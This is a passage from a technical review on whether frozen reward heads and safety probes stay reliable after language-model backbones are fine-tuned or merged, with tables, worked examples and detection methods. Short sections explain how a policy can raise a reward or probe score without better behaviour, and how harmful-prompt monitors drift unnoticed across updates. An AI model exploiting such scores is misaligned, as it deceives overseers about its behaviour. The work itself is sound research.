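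Procrustes worked better than ridge regression for Shire and Kim, but they had far fewer pairs than dimensions. Dingeto had 7,000 pairs, far more than the width of either kind of model. Someone realigning a reward head on a large backbone would need many thousands of texts before ridge regression, the more flexible map, became the better choice.

Probes don't always fail so quickly during training. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would answer benchmark questions correctly. On Apertus-8B, probes trained on early checkpoints still had AUCs of 0.72 to 0.77 on later ones. Small models trained from scratch may change more in 1,500 steps than an 8-billion-weight model does late in its training, so the number of training steps alone is a poor predictor of whether a head will still work.

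Another of Dingeto's experiments is closer to a reward head, because it trained linear heads and the backbone together. The heads predicted which of 64 chosen words had occurred in the recent text, and the training made this information easy to recover from Pythia-160M's activations. Dingeto then removed the heads and continued ordinary language-model training. New probes at each stage had these AUCs, averaged over two groups of words:

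| Further steps | Backbone trained with the heads | Control backbone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.98 and 0.99 | 0.77 and 0.80 |
| 250 | 0.83 and 0.85 | 0.77 and 0.80 |
| 2,000 | 0.79 and 0.81 | 0.77 and 0.79 |

Most of what joint training had added was gone after 250 steps. Dingeto fitted new probes at every stage, so the drop shows that a linear head could no longer recover the information and that realignment could not have brought it back. Training on fresh text from the original source had the same effect, so a change of subject was not the cause. Without the heads' loss term, nothing in the training kept this information easy to recover.

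The same could happen to a reward model. A language model probably represents some aspects of quality, such as whether a sentence fits its context, because they help it predict text. These representations should last. Finer distinctions learned only through reward training may fade if the backbone continues training on another objective. The analogy is loose, since Dingeto used one small model and simple facts about words, but it gives a reason to doubt that a jointly trained reward head would be as easy to repair as Duan's probes.

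Dingeto also found that applying the heads' loss on every tenth step was a partial remedy, with AUCs of 0.85 and 0.90 after 2,000 steps. A developer could try the same with a frozen reward head by mixing old preference pairs into the fine-tuning data and using the loss on those pairs to update only the backbone. No one appears to have tested this on a reward model.

### Reward heads and shared backbones

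No known experiment isolates the effect of fine-tuning the backbone under a frozen reward head. Such an experiment would train a reward model's backbone on something else while keeping the head fixed, score the same response pairs before and after, and compare the frozen head with a refitted one. The closest work concerns reinforcement learning systems in which the policy and the scoring head share one backbone.

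Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, normally needs four models: the policy, a frozen copy of its starting point, the reward model and a critic, which estimates the score an unfinished response will receive once complete. *Efficient RLHF* (2023) reduced this to one backbone with two linear heads, one to predict words and one to give rewards. Two sets of LoRA weights adapted the backbone, one for the policy and one for the critic.

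This design computes the reward with the critic's LoRA weights switched off, so the reward head still receives the same representation as before PPO began. *Efficient RLHF* also tried sharing one set of LoRA weights between the policy and the critic, which performed worse. That result isn't evidence about a frozen head, because the critic was training at the same time.

A more recent system, described in *Self-Rewarded Reinforcement Learning for Better-Structured Medical Explanations in Small Language Models* (2026), solves the problem by training the value head along with the LoRA adapters. The policy and the value function (the critic) share a Mistral model whose original weights stay frozen. The value head has the same linear form as a reward head, but it can adapt to changes in the representation. Neither system shows what would happen if a fixed reward head scored responses through a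 changing policy backbone.

Ravulapalli and Chadha's frozen probe gives rough evidence about that case, since its backbone was a policy in training. Its accuracy fell by 0.15, about twice as much as the refitted probe's. But the reward in that experiment came from coding tasks, not the probe, so training did not reward changes for raising the probe's score.

### Training the backbone on the head's own score

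Unrelated fine-tuning can move a score in either direction. Let θ be the backbone's weights and η a small step size. A step that reduces some other loss ℓ changes the score of a fixed text by approximately

Δr ≈ −η ∇r·∇ℓ

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to θ. This is positive for some texts and negative for others. A step that raises the score itself gives

Δr ≈ η ‖∇r‖²

which is never negative. The difference can be large, because a random movement of h is nearly perpendicular to w. Unrelated training has no particular reason to move h along w, but training on the score does.

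If the policy and the reward head share the changing backbone, there are two ways to raise the average score:

∇E[r] = E[r ∇log π] + E[∇r]

Here E is the average over responses that the policy π writes. The first term makes high-scoring responses more likely. The second changes the scores of responses without changing their text. A developer who trains the backbone by passing gradients back through the reward head includes the second term, so the score can rise even if the responses are no better.

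PPO leaves out the second term because it treats each score as a fixed number. With a separate reward model, or with the LoRA weights switched off as in *Efficient RLHF*, that term is zero anyway. If the reward head sits on the backbone that PPO is changing, any drift in the scores of fixed texts is a side effect of training.

Even so, the policy can benefit from accidental drift. Suppose that the original scores of 16 responses have a standard deviation of 1, and that the changed backbone adds an independent error with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. The response with the highest new score then has an average error of about +0.4, because a response is more likely to score highest if its error is positive. Reinforcement learning repeats this selection many times and makes the chosen responses more common. An error that is harmless on a fixed test set can therefore matter more during training.

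Experiments with probes confirm that this kind of optimisation is risky. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) found that a fixed probe is easy to exploit as a training target, so its score can improve while the model's behaviour stays the same.

If a developer computes rewards with a separate, unchanged copy of the whole reward model, the policy can raise its score only by writing different text. That text may still exploit the reward model's existing mistakes.

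## When the ranking holds but the scale moves

Duan and Tsatsos judged frozen probes by AUC, which can't show whether an update has pushed harmless prompts across a fixed threshold. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) points out that no measure based only on the order of scores reveals a change of scale.

Recall at a fixed false-positive rate doesn't reveal this either, because computing it normally means setting a new threshold for each model, whereas a deployed probe keeps its old one. Duan reported recall at a 1% false-positive rate, and *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* reported it at 10%. Shire and Kim instead kept the old threshold and counted the scores that crossed it.

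### Eighteen cells at a 1% threshold

Shire and Kim trained linear probes to separate harmful prompts from benign ones, using the older model's activations averaged over the tokens of the prompt. They set each threshold so that 1% of a set of benign prompts would reach it, then replaced the model and changed nothing else. They tested 16 public updates, two of them on two datasets, for a total of 18 update-dataset pairs. Because a 1% threshold depends on only about the ten highest scores out of 1,000, they redrew the calibration and test sets 1,000 times and averaged the results.

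A cell counted as damaged if its false-positive rate at least doubled or fell by at least half. Eleven of the 18 cells were damaged, ten by an increase and one by a decrease. The table shows six of the 18.

| Update | False-positive rate, after ÷ before | Harmful prompts detected | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to chat model | 17.4 | 39.6% → 79.1% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base to chat model | 6.8 | 41.3% → 68.1% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
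| OLMo-2-7B, base to fine-tuned model | 5.9 | 71.0% → 89.8% | 0.973 → 0.976 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, both base | 3.2 | 42.0% → 57.0% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| OLMo-2-7B, last step of post-training | 1.1 | 83.1% → 83.5% | 0.986 → 0.986 |
| Mistral-7B chat model, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.055 | 73.8% → 36.5% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

In the top row, the average false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. (The 17.4 is the average of the ratios from the separate draws, so it differs from the ratio of these two averages.) Detection also rose in all ten cells where false positives doubled. The probes still separated harmful prompts from harmless ones but flagged too many harmless ones. In the bottom row, the probe flagged too few prompts and missed most of the harmful ones. AUC changed by at most 0.0058 in any of the 18 cells, so a developer who checked only AUC would have missed the drift and approved every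 update.

Shire and Kim first ran nine cells, all starting from base models, and eight were damaged. Of the nine they ran later, mostly on chat models, three were damaged. The difference may not come from the kind of update, because the two groups also used different prompt formats. The damage extended beyond linear probes to a small nonlinear probe, whose false-positive rate at least doubled in seven of the first nine cells.

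In the variation most relevant to reward heads, Shire and Kim repeated the later nine updates with probes on the last token of the chat format. The false-positive rate fell to half or less in three cells and doubled in none. When the probes averaged over the user's message, it had fallen that far in one cell and doubled in two. They also chose the layer again for this test, so the token may not explain the whole difference. But the direction in which one probe's scores drift is clearly a poor guide to another's, even on the same update.

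Shire and Kim cite a concurrent study of OLMo-3-7B and Apertus-8B in which the rankings held but a 5% threshold drifted. They also note that Tsatsos's probes, whose AUC barely changed, flagged more harmless prompts that sounded harmful on the distilled models. Changing the inputs can have a similar effect. In *Cross-lingual Calibration of Pre-Generation Success Probes for Multilingual LLM Routing* (2026), probes trained on English still ranked problems in other languages usefully, but their probabilities were much less accurate.

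### The two-moment model

Shire and Kim explain most of the change with two numbers, the mean and the standard deviation of the benign scores. Their two-moment model takes each benign prompt's old score f and replaces it with

f̃ = μ₁ + (f − μ₀) · σ₁/σ₀

where μ₀ and σ₀ are the mean and standard deviation before the update, and μ₁ and σ₁ are those after it. The model then counts how many of the new values reach the old threshold T.

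The rates in the worst case are enough to estimate the change in both numbers, if we assume that the scores roughly follow a normal distribution. Put the old scores on a scale where μ₀ = 0 and σ₀ = 1:

1. A false-positive rate of 1.01% places T at 2.32.
2. After the update the rate is 15.12%, which places T 1.03 new standard deviations above the new mean, so (2.32 − μ₁)/σ₁ = 1.03.
3. Shire and Kim also tested a threshold set for a 5% rate, which lies at 1.64. The rate there rose 5.2-fold, to about 26%, so (1.64 − μ₁)/σ₁ ≈ 0.65.
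4. Solving the two equations gives σ₁ ≈ 1.8 and μ₁ ≈ 0.5.

The average benign score rose by about half an old standard deviation, and the standard deviation itself grew by about 80%. The shift alone would have raised the false-positive rate to about 3%, and the wider spread alone to about 10%. Together they raise it to 15%. These estimates are rough because real scores are not exactly normal.

Before seeing any test scores for the later updates, Shire and Kim predicted that the model would come within a factor of 1.5 of the actual change in at least 80% of cases. It came that close in 90.5% of 63 cases, which included several layers for each update. A version that allowed only a shift did so in 73.0%. Many of these cases were easy to match because they had hardly changed. Among the 22 that had moved, the full model was within the same range in 17 and the shift-only version in nine. The model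 can be used to explain a change but not to forecast one, because it needs the new scores.

Strict thresholds tend to be more vulnerable, because a small change in a distribution's mean or spread has a large proportional effect on its tail. At a 5% target, six of the 18 cells were damaged instead of 11. The five no longer counted as damaged had all been fairly close to the cutoff for damage, with rates between two and about three times the original.

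### Detecting the change without labels

A developer can turn the same idea into a check by keeping the benign prompts that set the threshold and scoring them again on the new model. With Φ̄(z) for the share of a normal distribution above z, the estimated change in the false-positive rate is

G = Φ̄((T − μ₁)/σ₁) / Φ̄((T − μ₀)/σ₀)

The check raises a flag if G is at least 2 or at most 0.5. In the worked case it is about 15. Shire and Kim computed the means and standard deviations from the stored prompts alone and tested the result on different ones. They compared several checks over 156 combinations of update, dataset and layer:

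| Check | Damaged cases flagged | Undamaged cases cleared |
|---|---|---|
| AUC falls by 0.05 or more, or ends below 0.70 | 1.9% | 100% |
| Estimated rate, G | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Count of stored prompts at or above T | 93.6% | 88.6% |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test | 96.6% | 54.3% |

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test checks for any difference between the old and new score distributions, so it also flags harmless ones. Counting is about as good as estimating and assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution. Neither method is exact, and on the update from Qwen2.5-7B's base model to its chat model, the estimate missed about two thirds of the few damaged layers.

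Centered kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how similar two models' representations are, would not have revealed the problem. Across the updates from base models, it never fell below 0.855 at any layer, and its lowest value for the worst-affected update was 0.918. Between Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, it stayed above 0.99 at every layer even though the false-positive rate more than tripled.

Shire and Kim also fine-tuned one model themselves to see whether the training data mattered. Adapters trained on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, moved the false-positive rate 5.5 to 5.8 times as far from its target, on a logarithmic scale, as adapters trained on general instructions for the same number of steps. As they had predicted, safety training moved benign prompts in a direction more nearly parallel to the probe's weights. But it also moved them further, so the experiment can't separate the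 effect of direction from that of distance. Longer training didn't increase the error, which was greatest after only 25 steps. Each adapter came from a single training run. If the pattern holds for reward heads, further training on preference data could disturb the scale of a frozen head more than training on an unrelated subject.

### Setting the threshold again

The simplest repair is to score the stored benign prompts on the new model and set the threshold so that 1% of them reach it. In the nine cells that began with base models, this returned the average false-positive rate to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. The repair requires no new labels, but it does require the prompts themselves, not just their old scores, and they must resemble the benign prompts that the probe scores in use.

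In the worst case, the probe had also lost a little discrimination, so detection after the repair was 35.1%, down from 39.6% before the update. The probe reached the 79.1% in the table only by raising the extra false alarms.

Live traffic is a riskier reference than stored prompts. Restandardisation, one method Shire and Kim tested, remeasures each coordinate's mean and standard deviation on the new model. It worked fairly well on a balanced mixture of harmful and benign prompts, like the one used to train the probe. On traffic with only 1% harmful prompts, it left the false-positive rate at 4.7 to 24 times its target, which was worse than no repair in eight of nine cells.

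Another method sets the threshold so that it flags the same share of traffic as before. This worked while the mix of traffic stayed the same. When the share of harmful prompts rose from 1% to 5%, the false-positive rate fell to less than a third of its target, because the threshold rose to keep the flagged share constant.

### Why realignment can pass one test and fail another

Realignment repaired every degraded probe in Duan's tests. In Shire and Kim's tests, AUC met Duan's standard in every comparison, but realignment often left the false-positive rate far from its target. The two results are compatible because Duan judged repairs by AUC alone, without a threshold. Duan's probes had also lost some of their ranking ability, which realignment could restore. Shire and Kim's frozen probes still ranked prompts well, and only their scale was wrong.

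A 1% false-positive rate is sensitive to small errors in that scale. Suppose realignment restores the mean and order of normally distributed scores perfectly but makes their spread 10% too small. The threshold then lies 2.33/0.9 = 2.58 standard deviations above the mean, and the false-positive rate is 0.49%, about half its target. A spread 6% too small or 8% too large is enough to put the rate off target by a factor of 1.5. AUC would be the same in all these cases.

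An error in spread is a likely cause of the actual misses, too. Both maps match the average representation of the prompts used to fit them. For Procrustes, the mean and standard deviation of the realigned scores accounted for the false-positive rate in every comparison, though they explained the ridge results less well. A developer who realigns a probe should therefore set its threshold again. The same applies to a realigned reward head with a fixed cutoff, and a head used for reinforcement learning also needs its spread checked.

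### What a change of scale does to a reward head

Nobody seems to have repeated these measurements on a reward head, so the rest is inferred from how developers use the scores. Suppose a new backbone turns every score r into r′ = s·r + c, with s positive.

Best-of-n selection is unaffected, since the same response still has the highest score. But a filter with a fixed cutoff can pass a very different share of responses. If the cutoff originally passed the top tenth, and the scores changed as the benign scores did in the worst case above, about a third would now pass. As with a probe, the fix is to rescore a stored set of responses and choose the cutoff that passes the original share.

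In reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, the objective becomes

E[r′] − β·KL = s·(E[r] − (β/s)·KL) + c

The best policy depends on β and s only through the ratio β/s, so halving the scores has the same effect as doubling β. Lambert explains that a larger β keeps the policy closer to its starting point, which leaves less room to increase reward.

If the starting policy's scores on a prompt follow a normal distribution with standard deviation τ, the best policy raises the average score by τ²/β, at a KL divergence of τ²/(2β²). With τ = 1 and β = 0.5, the gain is 2 and the divergence is 2. If the new backbone halves the scores, the gain in the original units falls to 1 and the divergence to 0.5, so training looks disappointing even though the head ranks responses perfectly.

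A wider spread is more dangerous. If the scores widen by a factor of 1.8, the same calculation gives a divergence of about 6.5, more than three times the intended distance. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the penalty is meant to keep the policy near the region where the reward model was trained. A frozen head whose scores have spread out can push the policy into text on which the reward model was never reliable, even at the usual β.

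Summing several rewards creates a different problem, because a change in one head's scale alters its weight relative to the others. Take two responses scored for helpfulness and safety:

| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Total | Total if helpfulness halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| B | 1.0 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 3.0 |

Each head still ranks the responses as it did before, but the total now favours B, so even best-of-n selection changes. Adding a constant to one head's scores would not have this effect.

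### What normalisation repairs and what it hides

Many training pipelines rescale rewards before using them, so some changes in scale don't affect the policy. Whether a change affects it depends on which statistics the pipeline uses to rescale and when it applies them.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples several responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's average score from each response's score, and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training encourages each response. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) notes that many implementations divide by the standard deviation by default, and Unsloth's *Advanced RL Documentation* lists this as the default. Both s and c cancel, except for a tiny effect from the constant that prevents division by zero. Since GRPO usually applies the KL penalty as a separate term weighted by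 β, halving every score barely changes the penalty's relative strength.

PPO pipelines tend to normalize rewards with fixed statistics. According to *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (2025), most open-source implementations subtract a mean and divide by a standard deviation, both computed on a calibration dataset, before subtracting the KL penalty. This corrects a change of scale if the developer measures both statistics again with the new backbone. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) measures them for each reward model before training begins. If the developer reuses statistics from the old backbone, the normalized rewards keep the full change of scale.

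*Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) likewise fixes each reward's mean and standard deviation before training, because statistics gathered during training fluctuate as the policy changes. These fixed values are useful only while the reward model stays the same, and replacing its backbone midway through training would make them wrong.

The order of the steps matters in *REINFORCE++* (2025), which subtracts the KL penalty from the reward first and normalises the result over the batch afterwards. If the scores have halved, then

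r/2 − β·KL = ½·(r − 2β·KL)

and normalisation removes the factor of ½ outside the brackets but not the doubled β inside them. The updates are about as large as usual, while the policy trains under twice the intended penalty.

Normalising a sum doesn't restore the weights within it either. In the helpfulness and safety example, GRPO would normalise the totals after the halved helpfulness score had already lost influence. *CorrGRPO* (2026) changes only what GRPO divides by, so it leaves the relative weights unchanged. *GDPO* (2026) solves the problem by normalising each reward within the group before adding them. *MO-GRPO* (2025) also normalises the separate objectives to avoid an imbalance of scale.

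Dividing by each group's standard deviation has a drawback even when the backbone hasn't changed. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) compares the scores {0, 0.5, 1} with {0.45, 0.5, 0.55}. The second group is nearly a tie, but after division both groups have almost the same advantages. In the paper's experiments, subtracting the mean without dividing led to faster improvement and higher peak rewards. A developer who skips the division keeps the real differences between prompts, but training remains sensitive to changes in the scale s.

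One compromise is to subtract each group's mean reward and divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch, an option described in Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*. This cancels a change of scale that is the same for every prompt, but not one that affects only some prompts. It also avoids inflating small differences between nearly equal rewards.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a more drastic method, GOPO, which uses only the order of the scores within each group. Any distortion that preserves this order then has no effect, but a near-tie counts as much as a clear difference.

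At worst, normalisation can hide the loss of the signal itself. Suppose that differences in quality originally gave a group's scores a standard deviation of 1. A new backbone shrinks this to 0.05 and adds unrelated error of the same size. The raw scores' standard deviation is now only 0.07, which is an obvious warning. GRPO scales it back up to 1, so the advantages look normal even though half of their variance is error. *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) recommends dropping prompts whose scores vary little, which would remove this group from training.

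Monitoring the raw scores would also reveal the collapse, but their mean and spread change during training because the policy writes different responses. Only scores on a fixed anchor set can distinguish a change in the head's scale from a change in the text.

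## Keeping a reward head on merged weights

Most of the evidence on fine-tuning and changes of scale came from probes. For merging, several groups have tested reward models directly by merging them and measuring how well the result ranks responses. In these studies, merging means combining networks that were trained differently, not adding a LoRA adapter to its own backbone.

### A reward model merged with a mathematics model

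Lin and colleagues developed DogeRM to teach a general reward model about a subject without collecting preference data on it. They trained the reward model from LLaMA-2-7B and merged it with language models that had started from the same weights, including MetaMath and MAmmoTH, which specialise in mathematics. The method has three steps, where λ is the domain model's share:

1. For each token that both models know, add λ times the domain model's embedding (the token's input vector) to 1 − λ times the reward model's.
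2. Average the weights of all the transformer layers in the same proportions.
3. Attach the reward model's head unchanged and discard the domain model's word-predicting layer.

No training follows. The table shows the percentage of RewardBench pairs that each model ranked correctly, with λ at 0.35.

| Reward model | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Code | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.8 | 47.6 | 44.6 | 78.9 | 68.2 |
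| Merged with MetaMath | 95.8 | 44.5 | 43.5 | 85.7 | 79.6 |
| Merged with MAmmoTH | 96.1 | 44.7 | 43.8 | 84.1 | 85.2 |
| Merged with a code model | 96.1 | 45.6 | 43.9 | 84.3 | 71.8 |

The frozen head still works on the merged backbone, and it is much more accurate in maths than it was before the merge. A Mistral reward model gained even more from a similar merge, with its maths accuracy rising from 55.0% to 85.0%. When Lin and colleagues instead fine-tuned the LLaMA-2 reward model on a small set of maths pairs, it did less well than the merged model, reaching only 68.7% accuracy in maths on RewardBench.

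Some of the maths gain may come from style. In RewardBench's maths pairs, the preferred response is a reference answer and the rejected one is a wrong solution by GPT-4, so a model trained on maths solutions might recognise the reference style without checking the working. Best-of-16 sampling is a better test because one language model writes all the candidates. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, the share of chosen answers that were correct rose from 35.3% to 40.7% with MetaMath and 40.5% with MAmmoTH. The improvement is real, but smaller than on RewardBench.

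The losses in hard chat and safety are harder to interpret because the original model already scored below the 50% expected from guessing in both categories. It ranked most safety pairs wrongly, so a fall from 44.6% to 43.8% is weak evidence that the head stopped scoring safety. In an appendix, Lin and colleagues report that safety accuracy also fell in the Mistral merge, while hard chat improved. They relate the safety losses to another group's finding that reward models do better on reasoning when their training data leave out safety. But DogeRM removes no data, so it is at least as plausible that averaging weakened what reward training had added.

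Accuracy can also change little even when many individual rankings change. Two heads with accuracies of 47.6% and 44.7% could disagree on as few as 2.9% of the pairs or as many as 92.3%. Even in code, where accuracy improved, Lin and colleagues found four problems that the original model had ranked correctly and the merged model got wrong, including one that asked for the derivative of a polynomial.

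### As the domain weight approaches 1

The merged model is the original reward model at λ = 0. At λ = 1, every shared weight comes from the domain model, so the original reward head sits on a backbone that never had reward training.

Lin and colleagues varied λ in steps of 0.05 and found that accuracy in maths and code fell at large values. They recommend values between 0.2 and 0.5. The head evidently needs a substantial share of the backbone it trained with, which fits the idea that joint training creates a direction that other networks lack.

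In maths, the score margin between preferred and rejected responses grew at first as λ rose, then shrank. In code it shrank throughout, even though accuracy at λ = 0.35 was 5.4 points above the original. In reinforcement learning, smaller margins would act like a stronger KL penalty.

### From text to images

A reward head trained only on text can even score answers about images. In *Transferring Textual Preferences to Vision-Language Understanding through Model Merging*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) merged text reward models with Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct, which consists of a language model, an image encoder and an adapter that feeds image information into the language model. Its developers froze the language model while training the adapter, so the language model's layers still correspond to those of other Llama-3.1-8B descendants. The merged model keeps the vision model's image encoder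 and adapter and the reward model's head.

Li and colleagues compared simple averaging with task arithmetic, which works with the changes that training made to the pretrained weights θ₀. If τ_v is the vision model's change and τ_r the reward model's, the two methods give

averaging: θ₀ + λτ_v + (1 − λ)τ_r

task arithmetic: θ₀ + λ(τ_v + τ_r)

Averaging always weakens at least one of the changes, while task arithmetic with λ = 1 keeps both in full. TIES and DARE are refinements meant to reduce interference between the changes. TIES drops the smallest changes and, where the two models changed a weight in opposite directions, keeps only the stronger direction. DARE drops changes at random and enlarges the rest to compensate.

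The main test was VL-RewardBench, which has 1,250 pairs of answers to questions about images. The best merge with Tulu-2.5-RM, a text reward model, combined DARE with task arithmetic.

| Model | General | Hallucination | Reasoning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text reward model | 43.2 | 31.4 | 54.1 | 38.9 |
| Averaging | 39.3 | 52.3 | 54.4 | 51.0 |
| Best merge | 49.2 | 61.7 | 61.0 | 59.7 |
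| Best merge, without the images | 44.8 | 38.3 | 58.8 | 44.5 |
| Guessing | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |

The text reward model did much worse than guessing because it often preferred answers that described things not in the picture. The best merge corrected most of this. Without the images, it lost about 15 of its 21 points of improvement, so the merged model does use what the adapter supplies. Its accuracy on general questions was still slightly below chance, but the same method with another text reward model, Tulu-3-RM, reached 63.4%, so the weakness doesn't affect every merge.

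Images didn't help everywhere. On the standard part of MMMU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions with pictures, best-of-8 selection with the same merged model was correct 30.3% of the time with images and 32.1% without them, compared with 29.2% for random selection.

Li and colleagues also report results for pure transplants, with all the weight on the vision model, from the 400 pairs they used to tune λ. The head from Tulu-2.5-RM ranked 47.0% of the pairs correctly and the head from Tulu-3-RM 51.3%. With their own reward models' language weights, the heads did only slightly better, at 49.8% and 51.5%. Those two scores are close to chance, so a transplant had almost no accuracy to lose on these pairs.

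The same 400 pairs did not work well for choosing a merge. In task arithmetic, setting λ to 0 removes both changes and leaves the reward head on the original pretrained language model. For Tulu-2.5-RM, this setting tied with λ = 1, the full merge, at 55.3%, and Li and colleagues needed another 100 pairs to choose between them. A validation set that barely separates these two settings needs to be larger or closer to the task.

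### Why merging can preserve a readout

Merging preserves what a head scores if small changes in weights have nearly additive effects. Ramé and colleagues note that when two reward models' weights are close, a Taylor expansion makes the merged model's score nearly the average of the two models' scores. Applied to a frozen head, the same expansion gives

r_merged ≈ (1 − λ) · r_old + λ · r_transplant

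where r_transplant is the old head's score on the domain model's backbone. The error in this approximation grows roughly with the square of the distance between the two sets of weights, so models that are twice as far apart have about four times the error.

Suppose the original model scores a correct solution at 1.0 and a wrong one at 1.4, while the same head on a maths backbone scores them at 2.0 and 0.8. At λ = 0.35, the merged scores are 1.35 and 1.19, so the correct solution now ranks higher.

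DogeRM's results show that this approximation is incomplete. The average margin in maths rose and then fell as λ increased, whereas a simple mixture of the scores at the two ends of the λ range would make it change in a straight line. The final normalisation and interactions between layers are possible causes.

Linear mode connectivity is a looser condition that doesn't require the scores to be additive. Two models φ₁ and φ₂ satisfy it if, for every λ between 0 and 1,

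Acc((1 − λ)φ₁ + λφ₂) ≥ (1 − λ) · Acc(φ₁) + λ · Acc(φ₂)

where Acc is the share of pairs ranked correctly. In other words, averaging the weights is never worse than averaging the accuracies. Ramé and colleagues found that this held for reward models that shared the same pretraining.

Shared pretraining matters because the hidden units of a network have no natural order. Swapping two units, along with their connections, leaves the output unchanged. Suppose one reward model tracks correctness in unit 1 and politeness in unit 2, and another, trained from different starting weights, does the reverse. A head with weights (1, 0) scores correctness on the first model. If a developer averages the two models equally, both units track the same equal blend of correctness and politeness, so the old head scores that blend and no new linear head can separate the two properties.

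Models fine-tuned from one pretrained network inherit the same arrangement of units, and fine-tuning usually changes the weights too little to alter that arrangement. A shared random starting point isn't enough, since Ramé and colleagues cite earlier work in which networks trained from scratch lacked linear mode connectivity even when they started from identical weights.

Linear mode connectivity also guarantees little for a frozen head. If a pure transplant had chance accuracy in maths, the condition would guarantee only 62% accuracy at λ = 0.35, less than the original 68.2%. It guarantees nothing about the scale of the scores or how they respond to edits.

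How the other model was trained may matter too. *Enough is as good as a feast* (2026) merged language models with TIES and measured how well they still followed instructions. Models trained by supervised fine-tuning lost 28.7% of their performance, while models trained by three reinforcement learning methods lost between 0.3% and 2.6%. These models used their word-predicting layers, not reward heads. If the same pattern holds for reward heads, a frozen head should work better after a merge with a maths model trained by reinforcement learning than after a merge with MetaMath or MAmmoTH, which were both trained by supervised fine-tuning.

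### How merging can weaken the signal

Averaging shrinks the features on which two models disagree. Suppose that a feature has variance σ² in both models and that its values in the two have a correlation of ρ. If merging simply averages the activations, the variance becomes

σ² · [(1 − λ)² + λ² + 2λ(1 − λ)ρ]

At λ = 0.35, the standard deviation falls to 98% of its original value if ρ is 0.9, but to 74% if ρ is 0. This shrinkage, called variance collapse when severe, can build up from layer to layer. Shared pretraining limits it by keeping ρ high.

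A transformer's normalisation steps can reverse shrinkage only if it affects all features equally, and a reward head is especially vulnerable to uneven shrinkage. If reward training created a feature that the maths model lacks, averaging reduces that feature to 65% of its size, while features common to both models stay the same size. This could explain why DogeRM's margins in code shrank.

Task arithmetic at full strength avoids this dilution. In one example from Li and colleagues, the text reward model gave an accurate description of a football match 2.17 and a less accurate one 2.28. Averaging the weights changed the scores to 1.90 and 1.60, a margin of 0.29. Task arithmetic gave 3.50 and 1.82, a margin of 1.68. Both merges ranked the pair correctly, but their scales are so different that a cutoff chosen for one would not work for the other.

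Merging can also shift the representation away from what the head was trained on, a problem known as representation bias. Like other shifts, this can change the ranking only if it differs between responses. Representation surgery, from a 2024 paper cited in *A Unified Generalization Framework for Model Merging* (2026), adds a small correction after merging that brings the representation closer to that of the original model for each task. Realignment has a similar purpose.

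For a merge like DogeRM, a correction that restored the old representation exactly would also restore every old score, including the mistakes in maths that the merge had fixed. A developer could instead fit the correction only on subjects where the original head was reliable. None of the reward-model merges described here used representation surgery, so its value for a frozen reward head is uncertain.

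### The old property or a new mixture

If a reward head keeps its meaning only when it ranks responses in the same order as before, DogeRM's head did not keep its meaning in maths. Merging with MAmmoTH raised accuracy by 17 points, so at least 17% of the maths pairs must have changed order. For the best vision merge, at least 30% of the hallucination pairs changed order.

The case that the head keeps its meaning is stronger if the property it scores is described more broadly. If the head originally scored something like "a good answer", the merged backbone may simply give it better information about which answers are good. The original reward model may already have placed solutions that looked right further along w, and the merged layers may make the same judgement more accurately.

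The gain on GSM8K supports this view, since a preference for style alone should help little when one model writes all the candidates. The vision results support it too, because most of the improvement depended on the images. Li and colleagues also had the vision model describe each image and passed the description to the text reward model. This gave the old head some information about the image without changing its backbone, but accuracy was only 43.8%. The descriptions may have left out details that mattered, so this result doesn't prove that the merged head scores a different property.

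Other results look more like a new mixture of strengths and weaknesses. Merging Tulu-3-RM by TIES raised overall accuracy on VL-RewardBench from 43.0% to 66.0%, but accuracy on reasoning fell from 56.6% to 50.9%. On TextVQA, which asks about text in images, best-of-8 selection with the merged model was right 28.3% of the time, only slightly better than with the original Tulu-3-RM (27.4%) and well below random selection (48.2%).

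Better information is the more likely explanation for most of the maths gain, but accuracy alone can't confirm it. A direct test would change one step of a solution from right to wrong without altering its style, then rewrite a solution in another style without altering its correctness. If the merged head's score changes more than the original's after the first edit, but no more after the second, the merged head is applying the old property better. Neither Lin and colleagues nor Li and colleagues ran such a test.

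### Averaging the heads as well

Reward models can also be merged with each other. In WARM, Ramé and colleagues first fit a reward head, then start several training runs from copies of it. The runs differ in data order, learning rate and other settings, and some start from different checkpoints of the same supervised training. Each run trains its head and backbone together, and WARM then averages the heads and backbones across runs. Starting from the same head keeps the backbones from drifting too far apart to average.

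WARM therefore doesn't test a frozen head. Its final head is an average of the heads that were trained with the backbones in the merge, so it should fit the merged backbone better than a head from just one of those models would.

Averaging the weights of both the backbone and the head also suppresses features that few runs learn. Ramé and colleagues consider a simplified model in which each run learns a given feature with probability p. If a developer averages the scores of many runs, the feature counts in proportion to p. If the developer averages the weights instead, the feature has strength p in the backbone and p again in the head, so it counts in proportion to p². A feature that 90% of runs learn then has a strength of 0.81, while one that 20% learn has a strength of 0.04.

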